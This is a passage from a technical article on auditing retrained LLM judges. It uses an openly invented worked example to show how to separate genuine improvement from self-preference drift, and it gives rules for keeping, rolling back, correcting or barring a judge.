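Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, uses one of these tests to approve changes that language-model agents make to themselves. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends the tests to audits in which the tester uses the results so far to choose what to examine next.

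### Telling a drifting judge from a drifting product

A team that adopts a new judge still has to monitor it. Li's method, which regrades fixed, human-labelled items, does this with two sequential tests. The first checks for a fall in the product's scores, and the second checks for a change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels. If the second test raises an alarm before the first, or soon enough after it, the method attributes the problem to the judge.

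With 200 labelled items, and the judge regrading one of them for every five new answers, the method found the Gemini upgrade in all 60 runs on chat answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 items and one regrading for every 20 new answers, it found the upgrade in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. With too little regrading, the method can also mistake a change in the judge for a change in the product. In a simulation where the judge became harsher, the smaller setup made this mistake in 48 of 60 runs on chat answers.

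An alarm shows that the judge's scores have changed relative to the human labels, but the change could be an improvement that brings them closer to those labels. The test can also miss taste drift because it tracks the average gap between the judge's scores and the human labels. If the judge started scoring its own answers higher and other answers lower, the two shifts could cancel out in the average. A team could test the judge's own answers separately from the others, although each test would have fewer items.

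### The audit of A and B

All the numbers in this audit are invented. A and B are two retrained versions of the old judge. The answering model hasn't changed, so the "own" answers are the same for all three judges. The sealed set contains:

- 1,000 pairs of an own answer and a rival's, with the own answer better in 700;
- 1,000 pairs in which two unrelated models wrote the answers;
- 400 pairs that test style, half of them adversarial pairs and half their mirrors.

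Every judge grades each pair in both orders, and the answer with the higher average probability wins, so there are no ties. The table gives changes from the old judge in percentage points, with one standard error.

| Measure | If the judge improved | If it drifted | Do the predictions differ? | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the ordinary set (own against rival) | Rises | Can rise | No | +2.0 ± 1.0 | +2.0 ± 1.3 |
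| Presentation flips | Usually fall | Can fall | No | −3.0 ± 1.0 | −4.0 ± 1.1 |
| Agreement with an unrelated judge | Usually rises | Can rise | No | +1.8 ± 1.0 | +1.6 ± 1.3 |
| Picks own answer, all pairs | Moves toward the true 70% | Rises | Only above 70% | +0.8 ± 1.0 | +12.0 ± 1.2 |
| Picks own answer when it is better | Rises | Rises | No | +2.0 ± 1.2 | +10.0 ± 1.4 |
| Picks own answer when it is worse | Falls | Rises | Yes | −2.0 ± 1.9 | +16.7 ± 2.5 |
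| Excess over matched control answers | Doesn't rise | Rises | Yes | −1.0 ± 4.0 | +13.7 ± 4.4 |
| Accuracy on unrelated models' answers | Rises | Doesn't rise | Yes | +3.0 ± 1.2 | +0.2 ± 1.2 |
| Accuracy when the wrong answer has the judge's style | Rises | Falls | Yes | +3.0 ± 2.5 | −14.0 ± 3.2 |
| Accuracy when the right answer has the judge's style | Rises | Rises | No | +1.0 ± 2.3 | +8.0 ± 2.6 |
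| Overconfidence when choosing own answer | Doesn't rise | Rises | Yes, if the mix of pairs is fixed | −1.1 ± 1.9 | +4.3 ± 1.9 |

Judges A and B look almost equally good on accuracy, flips and agreement with the unrelated judge. Neither gain in accuracy reaches two standard errors, so the team can't be sure from the ordinary set that either judge beats the old one.

The raw self-preference rate gives a first warning about B. The old judge picked its own answer in 65% of pairs, A picks its own in 65.8%, and B in 77%. A perfect judge would do so in 70%, so B's rate is too high, but the team can tell this only because it knows how often the judge's own answer is actually better.

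The difference is clear when the pairs are split by which answer is better. In the 300 pairs where the judge's own answer is worse, the old judge picked that answer 90 times, A picked it 84 times and B picked it 140 times.

B might still have become worse at grading these hard questions without favouring itself. To check this, the team runs the test from *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replacing each of the 300 worse answers with a matched control answer. The old judge votes for its own answer 30% of the time and for the control 28%. A's figures are 28% and 27%, and B's are 46.7% and 31%. B therefore votes for its own answer 15.7 points more often than for the control, with a standard error of about 3.3 points. Compared with the old judge, B's votes rose by 16.7 points for its own answers and 3 points for the controls, so about 13.7 points of the rise are specific to its own answers.

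A's excess fell by 1 point, but the 95% interval for that change runs from about −9 to +7. The audit shows no sign that A has drifted. It would probably have detected a drift as large as B's, but it could have missed a small one.

The pairs by unrelated models provide the best evidence that A has improved. The old judge was right on 750 of the 1,000 and A on 780. They disagreed on 140 pairs, of which A got 85 right and the old judge 55, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. B's total of 752 shows no gain.

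The style pairs show that B favors its own style even in answers its own model didn't write. Other models wrote all these answers, and an unrelated model restyled them. B is still 14 points less accurate when the wrong answer has B's style and 8 points more accurate when the right answer does. Not letting B grade its own model's answers would therefore not be enough to remove the bias.

B's confidence supports the same conclusion. Suppose all three judges report 86% confidence on average when they choose their own answer. The old judge is right in 86.2% of those cases, A in 87.2% and B in only 81.8%.

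If the eleven measures were independent and nothing had changed, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one would move by more than two standard errors. The team should therefore choose the deciding measures before it opens the sealed set. Accuracy on unrelated models' answers is the better test for improvement, and the excess over matched controls is the better test for drift. The other measures can help explain the result.

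### Keep, roll back, correct or bar

With those two measures, the decision is usually simple:

- If the judge has improved and its leaning hasn't grown, keep it.
- If it hasn't improved and its leaning has grown, roll it back.
- If neither has changed, keep the old judge, since a replacement makes older scores harder to compare.
- If it has improved and its leaning has grown, correct the leaning, bar the judge from grading its own family, or roll it back, depending on its use.

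The team keeps A and rolls back B. If the evidence on improvement is too weak to decide, the team keeps the old judge, as in SealedLoop, even though this will sometimes discard a small real gain. If the judge is hosted, the vendor may have withdrawn the old version, and the team then has to correct the new judge, restrict its use or find another.

The team needs to set a tolerance for "hasn't grown", and the right one depends on what the judge is for. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave their own model family 6.7 points of extra support on average. In the top ten of one well-known leaderboard, AlpacaEval 2.0, the typical gap between neighbours was only about 1.1 points, so a leaning of that size could easily reorder them. A judge that only filters out broken answers can have a larger leaning without doing much harm. Smaller tolerances also take more pairs to check. The audit used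 300 pairs, but the team would need nearly 20,000 of the same kind to measure a change in the excess to within 1 point.

In practice, a team can sometimes decide to roll back a new judge without testing it for drift. The self-trained judge that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues examined was no more accurate than before on the pairs both versions decided, and it left far more pairs undecided. Before retraining, a team should try a better prompt. Four chosen examples in the prompt cut the same model's order-dependent choices on ambiguous moral questions to 2.1%, compared with 6.6% after self-training. But with those examples, the model also accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of advice posts instead of 5.2%, so a new prompt needs an audit too.

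**Correcting the leaning.** Suppose a third judge, C, picks its own answer in 92% of the pairs where it is better and 36% of those where it is worse. Its discrimination, $d'$, is 1.76, well above the old judge's 1.37, but its criterion is −0.52, compared with the old judge's −0.16. The team can require a higher probability before it counts a vote for C's own answer. If that moves the criterion back to −0.16, C will pick its own answer in 85% of the pairs where it is better and 23% of those where it is worse. Both rates are better than the old judge's 80% and 30%.

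The same correction would only make B match the old judge. With its criterion back at −0.16, B would pick its own answer in about 80% of the first kind of pair and 30% of the second. Correcting a leaning is worthwhile only if the judge has also become better at telling answers apart.

The team has to fit the new threshold on pairs outside the sealed set, then check the corrected judge on the sealed pairs. It also has to know which answer in each pair the judge wrote. Rewriting the answers instead is less predictable, and Mahbub and Feng got mixed results with it.

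**Barring the judge from grading its own family** suits a judge like C when it compares many companies' models and other judges are available. The bar should cover the whole family because judges can also favour answers from related models. Outside judges should grade every pair that includes a model from that family, and each judge should score both answers in a pair. If C scored only the rival's answer and a harsher judge scored the family's, the bar would introduce a new bias against the family.

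A judge can also show a low measured leaning because its verdicts are unstable. Awuni and colleagues found that swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and in 78.8% for the Gemma judge. Averaging the two orders turns these pairs into ties, which removes the effect of position but can also hide a judge's preference for its own family. The team should check how often verdicts flip before deciding that a judge doesn't need barring.

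In the self-rewarding loop, the judge trains its own model by grading only its own answers. A separate threshold or calibration curve for those answers would therefore change nothing, and barring the judge from grading them would leave it with nothing to grade. If C leans toward a style, each round could reinforce that style. The team should train with the old judge or an outside one, but it can still use a corrected C for evaluation.

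### An order of work for a small labelling budget

A team comparing two judges needs to label only the sealed pairs on which the judges disagree. In the audit, A and the old judge disagreed on 108 of the pairs that included an own answer and on 140 of the others, so 248 labels would have been enough instead of 2,000. These labels don't measure either judge's overall accuracy or show the mistakes that both make.

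1. Write down the deciding measures, the tolerances and the number of labels, or the stopping rule for a sequential test.
2. Run the matched-control test on questions with known answers or test programs. This needs no human labels, and a judge like B would fail here.
3. Have the old and new judges grade sealed pairs by unrelated models. People then label the pairs on which the two disagree, without seeing either verdict.
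4. Do the same for open-ended pairs that include the judge's own answer, starting with those where the new judge has switched to its own answer. Labels from other models are least reliable on this kind of case. In *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), people agreed with a panel of model judges on 80.2% of all cases but on only 43.8% of those that the panel's labels had marked as self-preference bias.
5. Label a random sample of about 100 pairs on which the judges agree, to look for shared mistakes.
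6. Make the decision, and give the training loop only the outcome. Move the opened pairs to the development set and draw new ones for the next update.
7. If the new judge stays, use about 200 labelled items to monitor it, including answers from its own model and from others. The labels from steps 3 to 5 can supply many of them, but the team must keep those items out of training.
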